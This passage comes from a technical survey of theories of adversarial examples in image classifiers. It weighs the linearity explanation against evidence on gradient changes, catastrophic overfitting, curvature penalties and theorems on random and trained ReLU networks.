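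A more recent theory, from *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024), reverses the role of the low-variance directions. In its example of telling birds from insects, wing length varies widely and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies little but separates the rest. A robust classifier needs the beak feature, but gradient descent learns it slowly. The loss is steepest along the high-variance feature, which limits the size of each training step, and steps of that size make little progress along the flatter, low-variance direction. Training can therefore reach high accuracy long before the boundary is far from the data.

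Haldar and colleagues prove results of this kind for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. In their experiments, longer training and optimisers that correct for the uneven steepness made networks much more robust. Tanay and Griffin would expect longer training to increase overfitting and reduce robustness. Each account could hold for different data, because the beak distinguishes the classes, whereas x₂ in the two-coordinate example does not.

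### How much of the 2014 claim survives

Boundary tilting and linearity have much in common as explanations, although the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* lists them separately. An attacker still crosses a tilted boundary by aligning many small changes with the weights, as Goodfellow and colleagues described. The hard-margin SVM also supports their view that adversarial examples don't require non-linearity, since its flat boundary had nearly invisible ones.

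The claim that linearity in high dimensions is *sufficient* to cause adversarial examples does not hold. In the two-coordinate example, varying k changes the distance to the boundary a hundredfold while the classifier remains linear, accurate and two-dimensional. That distance depends on how the weights are oriented relative to the data.

The number of dimensions may still matter indirectly, because extra inputs can add directions in which the data hardly vary. Haldar and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work in which redundant inputs, such as blank background pixels, allow arbitrarily small adversarial perturbations. They also cite experiments in which removing low-variance directions with PCA failed to make models more robust, and they developed their theory of slow training to explain that failure.

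## How linear networks are over the length of an attack

The linear explanation depends on a claim about trained networks, that they respond almost linearly to changes near a real image. Goodfellow and colleagues supported it with the success of FGSM and a plot for a single digit. Later measurements seem to disagree, partly because researchers have tested three different claims about the path from an image x to the altered image x + δ:

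- *The network is exactly linear along the path.* In a ReLU network, this holds if no unit that affects the output switches on or off between x and x + δ.
- *The gradient changes little along the path.* Some units may switch, but the tangent plane at x still predicts the output at x + δ well.
- *One gradient step crosses the decision boundary.* FGSM's success is direct evidence for this claim only.

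A gradient step can fail to change the label on a perfectly linear function if the slope is too small, and it can succeed on a curved one. Suppose the correct class's lead is 1 − 0.2t − 1.8t² after a fraction t of the step. The tangent at t = 0 predicts that the lead will fall by 0.2 by t = 1. It actually falls by 2, which changes the label, and curvature accounts for nine-tenths of that fall.

The linear explanation requires many small aligned contributions to account for most of the change in the score. The network doesn't have to be exactly linear for this to hold, but a successful perturbation isn't enough to show that it does. For a score f with gradient ∇f, the change is the average of ∇f(x + tδ)·δ over the path from t = 0 to t = 1, and this average must be close to ∇f(x)·δ. The gradient's components perpendicular to δ can change a great deal along the path without affecting the average.

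### Counting the linear pieces

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested for exact linearity with ExactLine, a method that finds every point on a straight line between two inputs where a ReLU network passes from one linear piece to the next. The value entering each first-layer unit changes at a constant rate along the line, so it can cross zero only once. If the value starts at *a* and ends at *b*, and the two have opposite signs, it crosses zero a fraction *a*/(*a* − *b*) of the way along. ExactLine cuts the line at these points and repeats the calculation for the next layer within each piece.

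In the earlier two-unit network, with the score h₁ − 5h₂, the second unit's input goes from −0.1 to 0.1 along the line from (0.5, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.4), so the unit switches on halfway. The score rises from 0.7 to 0.75 and then falls to 0.3, although extrapolating from the gradient at the start gives a steady rise to 0.8.

Sotoudeh and Thakur drew lines from MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images to their FGSM versions, and to versions with random changes of the same size. The FGSM lines crossed many of the network's linear pieces, and tended to cross more per unit of length than the random lines did. For ordinarily trained networks on one of the two datasets, the median ratio of FGSM to random crossings per unit of length was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios lay between 0.99 and 1.76. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that these results falsified the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation.

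The counts of linear pieces refute exact linearity, but Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only near-linearity. Counting pieces also ignores how sharply the function bends between them. A function with a thousand pieces whose slopes all lie between 0.99 and 1.01 is almost straight, while the single bend in the two-unit example reverses the direction of the score. Alignment may even cause the higher count along FGSM lines. If aligned changes move the values inside a network further than random noise does, they will push more units across zero.

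Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged that the argument needs only a reasonably constant gradient, so they also measured how much the gradient changes. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each piece of the FGSM line, weighting the pieces by length. The average error was above 250%, which is strong evidence that the gradient changes a lot. However, the tangent plane can still predict the effect of an FGSM step when the gradient changes this much.

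Suppose an input has 3,072 coordinates and a gradient whose entries are all 1 or −1. Just after the path begins, each entry rises or falls at random by 2.5, a 250% error. Per unit of ε, the original entries add 3,072 to the loss along the sign step. The random changes mostly cancel, typically contributing 2.5 × √3,072 ≈ 139, so the original estimate is off by less than 5%. But the new gradient has an ℓ1 norm of about 7,680, so an attacker who recomputed the signs could raise the loss 2.5 times as much. FGSM would therefore raise the loss roughly as much as predicted, but far less than the best attack could. Gradient changes in a real network may not be random, so the example shows only that a 250% error in the gradient entries is compatible with an accurate estimate of the change in loss.

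Part of the 250% figure may also come from the shape of the loss function, if the figure refers to the gradient of the loss rather than of the class scores. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe their reference gradient as the one FGSM uses, which is normally a gradient of the loss, and the usual loss is curved even when the scores are exactly linear. In the earlier logistic regression example, the sign step took the margin from 4 to −5.8. Along that path, the gradient of the loss keeps its direction but becomes 55 times longer. Its average error relative to the starting gradient is more than 3,000%, although the score is linear.

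### Predicting vulnerability from the gradient

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested two consequences of the first-order estimate. If the estimate is accurate enough, networks with larger loss gradients should be more vulnerable, and penalising the gradient during training should protect a network about as well as adversarial training does.

The second prediction follows from the training method of 2014, which minimises the average of the ordinary loss and the loss after an attack. Replacing the loss after the attack with its first-order estimate gives

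½[L(x) + L(x + δ)] ≈ L(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖_q,

where ‖g‖_q is the dual norm of the input gradient. To first order, then, training on FGSM examples is the same as penalising the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Training on single-step ℓ2 attacks corresponds to penalising its ℓ2 norm, a technique that Drucker and LeCun had proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They trained some with a gradient penalty and others on single-step attacks or seven-step PGD, varying the strength of each method. They then attacked every network using PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1.3 levels of an 8-bit colour value.

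Both predictions held. The average size of a network's gradient almost determined how vulnerable it was, regardless of how it was trained. Gradient penalties and adversarial training, including PGD training, gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The share of images that fooled the network varied considerably between attacks, but under each attack it rose almost in proportion to the average gradient size.

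This is good evidence that first-order effects explain much of the difference between networks. It doesn't show that the estimate is accurate for any one of them, because an estimate that was always half the true value would rank them in the same order. Something similar happened in the same researchers' experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to 256 pixels per side. Gradients at the original images were on average only half as large as those nearby, even though the attack limit was a fifth of one 8-bit step. The curvature of the loss function may also account for part of that gap.

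The two groups measured different quantities at different distances:

| | Sotoudeh and Thakur | Simon-Gabriel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of perturbation | Apparently about 3% of the pixel range, from the label "FGSM + 3%" on a figure | 0.5% of the pixel range |
| Networks | MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary or robust training | One small CIFAR-10 design, trained with many penalties and attacks |
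| Quantity measured | Linear pieces and changes in the gradient along the path from each image | Average gradient of each network, compared with the share of images fooled |

If the curvature stays constant, the relative error of the first-order estimate grows in proportion to the size of the perturbation, so it would be six times larger at 3% than at 0.5%. Both sets of results could therefore hold for the same network, with a gradient that changes a great deal over 8 steps and still indicates how vulnerable the network is at 1.3 steps. Neither group reported the ratio of the average slope along δ to the slope at the start, which would show how linear the networks are over the usual limit of 8/255.

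### Steep functions and curved functions

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that the same change in input crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces in robust networks than in ordinary ones. They trained the robust networks with PGD or with DiffAI, which uses guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs. *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) found that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved. It seems odd that robust networks are more linear if linearity causes adversarial examples.

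A function can be linear without being steep. The table gives four ways the lead of the correct class might change as the attacker moves from t = 0 to the limit at t = 1. The label changes when the lead falls below zero.

| Lead of the correct class | Tangent's prediction at t = 1 | Actual lead at t = 1 | Lowest lead on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep and straight: 1 − 2t | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Gentle and straight: 1 − 0.2t | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
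| Gentle at first, then bending down: 1 − 0.2t − 1.8t² | 0.8 | −1 | −1 |
| Steep at first, then bending up: 1 − 6t + 6t² | −5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The two straight functions are equally linear, but only the steep one is vulnerable. The linear explanation concerns steep straight functions, whose large slope is the sum of many small contributions. Successful adversarial training produces straight functions with a gentle slope.

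How linear a network is also depends on the distance over which linearity is measured. A network that was nearly constant around each training image would be almost perfectly linear inside each norm ball, with a slope near zero, but strongly nonlinear between balls. It would be more linear than an ordinary network over the length of an attack but less linear over the whole input space.

### One gradient step or many

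PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so its advantage over FGSM is indirect evidence of how much the gradient changes. On ordinary networks, one step causes most of the loss in accuracy. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026), a CIFAR-10 network classified 90.8% of unaltered images correctly. Under FGSM, its accuracy fell to 61.8% at a perturbation limit of 1/255 and to 14.5% at 8/255. PGD usually reduces the accuracy of such networks to nearly zero at the larger limit.

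Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that the linear explanation does not easily account for PGD's advantage, and that this suggests local nonlinearity is a critical factor. They make this point in a review of earlier theories and don't measure the effect. PGD's advantage is evidence that the gradient isn't constant, but it is weaker evidence against the linear explanation, because one step was enough for more than four-fifths of the images that the ordinary network had classified correctly.

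PGD can also beat FGSM when the class scores are exactly linear. With more than two classes, the gradient of the loss weights each wrong class by its current probability. FGSM's single step is therefore based on a mixture of wrong classes, while PGD recomputes the gradient at each step and can shift towards one wrong class as that class's probability rises.

The comparison changes after adversarial training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked it within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The table gives the network's accuracy.

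| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The gap between FGSM and PGD is smallest for the network trained on PGD examples, which is expected if PGD training makes the loss more linear. The remaining gap of about 10 points implies that the gradient still changes within the ball. As PGD moves, some entries of the gradient change sign, and PGD can reverse its changes to those pixels, whereas FGSM changes every pixel using the gradient's sign at the original image. If the correct class has only a small lead after the FGSM step, a slightly better perturbation is enough to change the label.

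The gap of 95 points for the network trained on FGSM examples has a different cause.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training is attractive because it needs only one extra gradient calculation per training step, while PGD training may need seven or more. But training on FGSM examples lowers the loss at only one point in each ball, the end of the sign step. A network can achieve this by becoming less steep, which makes it more robust, or by bending its loss so that this point is safe but nearby points are not.

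The last function in the earlier table, 1 − 6t + 6t², behaves in the second way. The correct class leads by 1 at both the original image and the end of the full step, so FGSM fails. Halfway along, the lead is −0.5, so an attacker who takes shorter steps succeeds. FGSM training never includes the halfway point, so the training loss doesn't penalize the error there.

This also helps explain how accuracy under FGSM can exceed accuracy on unaltered images. The attacker uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about that label. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) called this effect *label leaking*.

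In *Fast Is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) described networks whose accuracy under PGD rose steadily during FGSM training and then collapsed to almost zero within a single epoch (one pass through the training data). They called this failure *catastrophic overfitting*. They were able to train robust networks at the usual perturbation limit for CIFAR-10 by starting each FGSM step from a random point in the ball.

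Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that the random start doesn't prevent the collapse in general. It mainly makes the perturbations smaller on average, and the collapse returns when the perturbation limit is larger. They also produced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer, so depth isn't required. Even one filter could make such a network highly nonlinear within the range of allowed perturbations.

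Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of

1 − cos(g(x), g(x + η)),

where η is a random point in the ball and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. In the earlier example of a gradient with a 250% random error, the cosine is about 0.37, so the penalty would be 0.63. A steep, straight function incurs no penalty, because the cosine depends only on direction. The FGSM examples discourage steepness, and the penalty keeps the gradient direction stable enough for FGSM to remain a useful attack. With GradAlign, FGSM training worked at larger limits and came closer to PGD training.

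Catastrophic overfitting weakens one piece of evidence from 2014, the maxout network that resisted FGSM much better after training on FGSM examples. A network can resist FGSM just because its loss has become more curved. Catastrophic overfitting also shows that adversarial examples don't require a network to be nearly linear over the length of an attack, since a network trained on FGSM examples can be sharply curved and still misclassify an adversarial version of every image.

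### Penalising curvature

If curvature can hide adversarial examples from FGSM, it can also bring them closer. Suppose the loss must rise by c before the label changes. Let the gradient have length ‖g‖₂ and let the loss curve upwards at a constant rate ν in the direction of the attack. The smallest successful perturbation then has a length r that satisfies

‖g‖₂r + (ν/2)r² = c.

With ‖g‖₂ = 1 and c = 1, r is 1 when there is no curvature, 0.5 when ν = 4, and 0.25 when ν = 24. The gradient at the image is the same in all three cases.

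In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a quadratic approximation of this kind to relate robustness to low curvature. They then trained networks by penalizing curvature instead of using adversarial examples. The penalty grows with the squared length of the difference between the gradient at an image and the gradient a short distance away, along the sign of the gradient. The resulting networks were nearly as robust as adversarially trained ones.

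Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised the largest error of the tangent plane anywhere in the ball:

γ = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ|, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The change in loss is at most |g·δ| + γ, so an attack can't change the loss much if both terms are small. The method penalises both terms, measuring |g·δ| at the perturbation where the tangent plane is least accurate. Finding that perturbation still takes an inner search, but a few steps are enough, so training was much faster than PGD training. On ImageNet, the method reached 47% accuracy under a strong attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, the best result at the time.

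These experiments count against a simple reading of the 2014 claim, that making a network less linear should make it safer. But they don't separate linearity from steepness, because they penalise the curvature of the *loss*. For logistic regression, the curvature of the loss along any direction is p(1 − p)s², where p is the predicted probability and s is the slope of the score in that direction. Penalising this quantity discourages steep scores even though the scores have no curvature.

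The same formula explains how a curvature penalty can work without an explicit penalty on the gradient. In the logistic regression example with a margin of 4, the loss rises from 0.018 to 5.80 under attack, but the first-order estimate of the rise is only 0.18. When the model classifies an image confidently, the gradient of the loss is close to zero at that image, so nearly all of the rise comes from curvature.

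### Accuracy loss under FGSM as a measure of linearity

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) use a much simpler test of linearity. They study *unlearnable examples*, images that their owner perturbs faintly before publication so that a network trained on them learns little of use. Liu and colleagues generate the perturbations with a linear classifier, and propose that this method and others work by making deep networks behave more linearly. They measure linearity by the drop in accuracy under FGSM, reasoning that FGSM exploits local linearity.

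One test compared a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with half of the training images perturbed to a network trained only on unaltered images. At a limit of 1/255, FGSM lowered the first network's accuracy from 89.7% to 45.3% and the second's from 87.7% to 59.7%, so the first network lost 16.4 percentage points more. Seven other methods of making images unlearnable produced extra drops of 9.6 to 25.4 points at the same limit.

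These results show that the perturbed training images made networks more vulnerable to FGSM, but not that the networks became more linear. Accuracy under FGSM also depends on how steep the scores are and how far each image starts from the boundary. For example, 1 − 2t and 1 − 0.2t in the earlier table are both straight, but only 1 − 2t fails under FGSM.

On real networks, Liu and colleagues' measure can rank linearity incorrectly. In the results of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, FGSM lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 62.5 points and the PGD-trained network's by 31.2. By Liu and colleagues' measure, the ordinary network would be more linear. But Sotoudeh and Thakur's count of linear pieces and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' measurements of curvature both suggest that PGD training makes networks more linear.

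Liu and colleagues also report evidence that the network became steeper. They computed the singular values of its Jacobian, which measure how strongly the outputs respond to small input changes in different directions. After training on fully perturbed data, the largest singular value rose from 69.0 to 72.8 on average and the smallest from 0.33 to 0.80. A steeper network would lose more accuracy under FGSM even if it were no more linear than before. To separate the effects of steepness and linearity, the researchers could divide the actual change in the class scores by the change the gradient predicts, or compute the cosine that GradAlign uses.

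## Theorems about random and trained networks

Several theorists have tried to prove that neural networks are typically vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, and most began with networks whose weights are random. Training starts from random weights, so a theorem about them describes a network before training. Probability theory can also describe random weights exactly, but nobody has a usable formula for the weights that training on photographs produces.

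The simplest case is a linear score w·x. Suppose the input x has d coordinates of typical size 1, so its Euclidean length ‖x‖ is √d, and each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The weight vector w then has a length close to 1, and the score is approximately standard normal. The distance from x to the nearest point where the score changes sign is |w·x|/‖w‖, which is below 2 for about 95% of weight vectors. With d = 10,000, ‖x‖ is 100, so for those weight vectors a perturbation 2% as long as the input is enough to change the sign.

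The theorems extend this result to networks with hidden layers. A random network has not learned any classes, so theorists call a perturbation adversarial if it is much shorter than the input and reverses the sign of the network's single output.

### Networks with shrinking layers

In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) studied fully connected ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. They proved that for any fixed input x of dimension d, almost every choice of random weights allows an adversarial perturbation of length about ‖x‖/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that gradient descent with small enough steps finds it. The result therefore holds for most inputs from any data distribution, including those that some other classifier could handle robustly.

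The proof compares the size of the output with the length of the gradient. If ‖x‖ = √d, the output is very likely to be at most √(ln d), or about 3 when d = 10,000. When the gradient passes back through a random matrix that turns many numbers into far fewer, it keeps at least a fixed fraction c of its length, even if many ReLUs are off. After t layers, the gradient's length is at least cᵗ everywhere near x. An attacker who follows the gradient for a distance of √(ln d)/cᵗ changes the output by at least √(ln d), which reverses its sign.

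This argument requires the gradient's norm to stay large, but its direction can change. It therefore supports the claim that random networks are steep more directly than the claim that they are nearly linear. The guaranteed distance grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Daniely and Schacham also ran a small experiment on networks of 2 to 8 layers trained to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They scaled every image to a length of 28. For most of the 1,000 images they tested, gradient descent found an adversarial perturbation a few units long.

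### One gradient step

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, removed the requirement that layers shrink and came much closer to the 2014 argument. Their network has one hidden layer of k units:

f(x) = (1/√k) · [a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x)].

The function ψ is the activation, such as a ReLU. Each weight vector wᵢ has normally distributed entries with variance 1/d, each aᵢ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and ‖x‖ = √d. The proof uses three properties of this function.

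**The output has a size of about 1.** Each wᵢ·x is a standard normal variable. The k terms have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum is of order √k, and the output is that sum divided by √k. For ReLUs, the output's standard deviation is √½, or about 0.71.

**The gradient of a random ReLU network has a length of about √½, or 0.71.** The gradient is (1/√k) times the sum of the vectors aᵢψ′(wᵢ·x)wᵢ. Each wᵢ has a length close to 1, and random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the squared length of the sum is close to the sum of the squared lengths. About half the ReLUs are on, so the gradient's squared length is about ½.

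**The gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d.** For a smooth activation, moving a distance r changes the gradient by at most about r/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The network is therefore almost linear over these short distances, though it can be far from linear over distances comparable to ‖x‖.

When the output and its gradient both have size 1, a step of constant length can reverse the output's sign, while ‖x‖ grows like √d. To make this rigorous, Bubeck and colleagues bound the error of the first-order estimate by the largest relative change in the gradient along the step. They choose a step that this estimate predicts will change the output by at least ten times its original size, and show that the gradient changes by at most 10% along the way. The output therefore moves by at least nine times its original size in the intended direction, which reverses its sign.

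The table shows these scales for a very wide ReLU network with d = 10,000 and ‖x‖ = 100. The gradient is nearly perpendicular to x, so the share of ReLUs that switch on or off is roughly the angle between x and x + δ divided by 180 degrees.

| Length of gradient step | Typical change per coordinate | First-order change in output | ReLUs that switch | Relative change in gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
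| 1 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.3% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 7.1 | 3% | 25% |
| 100 | 1 | 71 | 25% | 71% |

A step of about 0.67 is enough to reverse the sign of the output for half of all random networks, and a step of 3 is enough for nearly all of them. A step of length 1 in a random direction typically changes the output by only 0.007.

### Network width and universal perturbations

The theorem for smooth activations holds for any number of hidden units k from a constant up to a limit that grows almost exponentially with d. The ReLU version requires k to be at least of order d·log²(d) and well below exp(d^0.24). ReLUs are harder to handle because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Bubeck and colleagues therefore bound how many units can switch over very short distances, instead of how fast the gradient changes. The upper limits on width arise because the bound must hold for every short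 perturbation at once, and it weakens with the logarithm of the width.

These conditions are for very large d and are of little use for networks of ordinary size. If all the unspecified constants in the ReLU theorem were 1, the width at d = 10,000 would have to be both above about 850,000 and below about 310. Simulations suggest that the conclusion holds well beyond the conditions required by the proof. With one hidden layer and values of d and k above 50, a gradient step reversed the sign of the output for all 10,000 combinations of network and input. The same happened with up to six hidden layers, although deeper networks needed larger d and k to reach 100%.

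For ReLUs, the attacker can replace the gradient with the direction a₁w₁ + … + aₖwₖ, which doesn't depend on the input. At any x, about half of these terms belong to active units, and they sum to the gradient, up to a scale factor. The other terms sum to a vector of about the same length that is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The full sum is therefore about 45 degrees from the gradient, so a step along it must be about 1.4 times as long to have the same first-order effect. This perturbation is universal except for its sign, since the attacker must subtract it when the output is positive and add it when the output is negative.

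The results of 2020 and 2021 did not cover ReLU networks with about as many hidden units as inputs. Bubeck and colleagues also left open the case of exponentially wide networks, and had only experimental evidence for networks with several hidden layers whose widths don't decrease from one layer to the next.

### More layers and other activations

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved the result for any fixed number of layers. Layer widths may rise and fall, provided the narrowest layer isn't extremely narrow compared with the widest. The perturbation's length is again of order ‖x‖/√d, multiplied by a constant that grows exponentially with depth.

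Their proof also shows that the gradient is nearly constant around x. To cover all perturbations in a ball, it checks a fine grid of points and then extends the result to the points between them. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension. After a layer of 100 units, however, the ball's image has at most 100 dimensions, so a much smaller grid is enough. The narrowest layers therefore determine how well the proof controls the layers after them.

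Some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the number of layers grows like a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network has a constant probability of computing a function whose output barely changes with the input. Such a network therefore has no adversarial examples.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the earlier theorems' upper limit on width, which had left open the possibility that exponentially wide networks are safer. They also allowed any continuous, non-constant activation whose derivative exists and is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial. Their theorems cover both two-layer and deeper networks.

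Montanari and Wu needed a weaker form of linearity. They proved only that the network is nearly linear along its own gradient. This is difficult to prove because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the function. In a two-layer network, the inputs to the hidden units at x determine each unit's slope. Once those inputs are fixed, the parts of the weight vectors perpendicular to x are still random and independent of them, so Montanari and Wu could treat most of the gradient as a fresh random vector.

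The size of the input matters for some activations. If each unit outputs zero until its input exceeds 1, and ‖x‖ is much smaller than √d, every unit is likely to output zero, so a small perturbation doesn't change the network's output.

Daniely and Schacham conjectured that random convolutional networks are vulnerable too. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves this for convolutional ReLU networks of any constant depth and any width. For activations with ψ(−t) = −ψ(t), such as the hyperbolic tangent, only the first layer has to be convolutional.

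The 2025 proof uses the fact that, in high-dimensional space, if a set contains half of all rotations, almost every other rotation is close to one in the set. This type of argument can show that some nearby input gives an output of the opposite sign without estimating how much the gradient changes. Near-linearity may therefore help more to explain why one gradient step finds adversarial examples than why they exist.

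### Do these theorems confirm the 2014 explanation?

Bubeck and colleagues describe their theorems as "a theoretical confirmation of the hypothesis" that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed. This description is reasonable for random networks, because the mechanism in the proof is the same: many small aligned changes add up along a nearly constant gradient. The proof also explains why a single step succeeds.

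Goodfellow and colleagues attributed near-linearity to engineers' preference for units that are easy to train, but in the theorems it comes from averaging over many random weights in many dimensions. Montanari and Wu's theorem even applies to units that square their input, so choosing more strongly curved units would not protect a random network.

The larger problem is that training changes the relationship between the weights and the data. In the linear example, w·x stays near 1 because w is chosen independently of x. If w pointed along x and had length 1, the score would be √d = 100, and the attacker would need a perturbation of length 100 to reverse its sign. This is Tanay and Griffin's objection about the ratio of the attack's effect to the original score. A random network has small scores by construction, but training is meant to produce large ones on real inputs.

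Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) point out in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that "trained networks are clearly not random", so properties of random networks may disappear during training. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements suggest that the gradients of trained networks can change considerably over the length of an attack.

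### Networks that keep much of their random start

Some of the random-weight results still hold if training moves the weights only a little. Theorists study this kind of training, called *lazy training*, because they can prove that very wide networks learn successfully this way. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) considered two-layer ReLU networks with m hidden units in which each unit's weight vector ends within a constant times 1/√m of its starting value.

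With inputs scaled to length 1 and starting weights of variance 1, the output is of order 1 and the gradient is of order √d. The m small movements can together change the output by a constant amount, so the network can still learn, but they hardly affect the length of the gradient. A single gradient step of length about 1/√d therefore still reverses the output's sign if the width is between about d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24).

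With high probability over the starting weights, the theorem applies simultaneously to every network in this neighbourhood, however it was trained. For any distribution of inputs of length 1, each of these networks has an error of at least 90% under perturbations of length about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Adversarial training therefore can't help unless it moves the weights outside the neighbourhood. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the predicted class, so the result also covers scaled-up versions of these networks.

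In experiments, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy under attack fell sharply when perturbations reached a length of about 1/√d. Accuracy under attack improved as they let the weights move further from their starting values. The theorem is therefore strong evidence about lazy training, but it may not apply to practical networks whose weights move a long way.

Random weights can also remain after training when the data occupy only part of the input space. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies inputs that lie in a linear subspace. The network starts with standard random weights, and only its first layer is trained.

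Each gradient update to a unit's weights is a combination of training inputs, so it lies in the same subspace as those inputs. Training therefore never changes the part of the weight vector perpendicular to the subspace. With d = 10,000 and a 100-dimensional subspace, that part accounts for about 99% of each weight vector's initial squared length.

If half the ReLUs are on, the input gradient has a random component of length about 0.7 in the directions perpendicular to all the data. Suppose training raises the output to 5 for an input of length 100. By the first-order estimate, a perturbation of length about 7 in those perpendicular directions is enough to reverse the output's sign. The random component resembles the cancelling weights on copied pixels, and weight decay or smaller starting weights should likewise reduce the vulnerability.

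### Training that favours vulnerable networks

Vardi and colleagues proved that training itself can lead to a vulnerable network, whatever weights it starts from. They studied two-layer ReLU networks with a logistic or exponential loss, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Lyu and Li, and also Ji and Telgarsky, had shown where such training leads. Once the network classifies all its training data correctly with a small enough loss, the direction of its weights approaches one that satisfies the first-order conditions for the following problem:

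minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

Here θ contains all the network's weights and biases, and yᵢ is the label, 1 or −1. Many networks may fit the data, but training favours those that fit it with small weights. Theorists call such a preference an *implicit bias*. For a linear classifier without a bias term, smaller weights with the same scores put the data farther from the boundary, but this need not hold for a network.

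Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with d training inputs, each with one coordinate equal to √d and the rest equal to zero. Half have the label 1 and half have −1. Two networks with one hidden unit per input both fit these labels:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of unit j | 2xⱼ/d | xⱼ/d |
| Bias | −1 | 0 |
| Output on each training input | 1 or −1, as labelled | 1 or −1, as labelled |
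| Perturbation at d = 10,000 | At least 50 needed to reverse the sign | 2.83 turns 1 into −1 |

In the first network, the negative biases keep every unit except one well below the point at which it switches on. In the second, the other 9,999 units are exactly at that point. An attacker can add 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to the negative class. Each corresponding unit then lowers the output by 0.0004, for a total of 2. Training favors the second network, which is less robust, because its weights and biases are smaller.

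As in the 2014 argument, thousands of tiny contributions add up. But the second network isn't linear at the training inputs, where almost all its units are close to switching. Aligned contributions can therefore make a network vulnerable even where it isn't locally linear.

The general theorem assumes that the training inputs have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another, and that each class makes up at least a fixed share of the data. It also limits the number of training inputs, n. Training then leads to a network for which a single perturbation, of length at most a constant times √(d/n), reverses the output on every training input. The attacker subtracts it from positive examples and adds it to negative ones. Reversing the outputs of a sufficiently wide robust network for the same data would require perturbations of order √d.

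The perturbation points along the sum of the inputs multiplied by their labels, y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ. This direction depends only on the data, so the perturbation also works against every other two-layer network that this training could produce. It is a theoretical example of both universal perturbations and transfer.

The theorem covers only small datasets. For random inputs, n can be at most about √d/log d, which gives a perturbation of length about d^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Vardi and colleagues therefore tested training sets of up to d^1.5 random inputs, with d between 100 and 1,000. A single perturbation much shorter than √d still reversed the output on at least 92% of the training inputs, and changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made little difference. But these inputs had random labels, so the experiments can't show whether networks that classify new inputs correctly are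 equally vulnerable.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) addressed new inputs. Its data form k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and the inputs vary randomly around them. The training set needs at least k·(ln d)² examples, an average of about 85 per cluster at d = 10,000, so it very likely includes some from every cluster. The number of examples can also be much larger than d.

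Under these conditions, whatever the network's width, training leads it to classify nearly all new inputs correctly. If both classes have a fixed share of the clusters, a single perturbation of length about √(d/k) reverses the output on nearly all of these inputs. A robust network exists whose output can be reversed only by a perturbation longer than √d/8. When k is large, the trained network is therefore clearly less robust than it could be.

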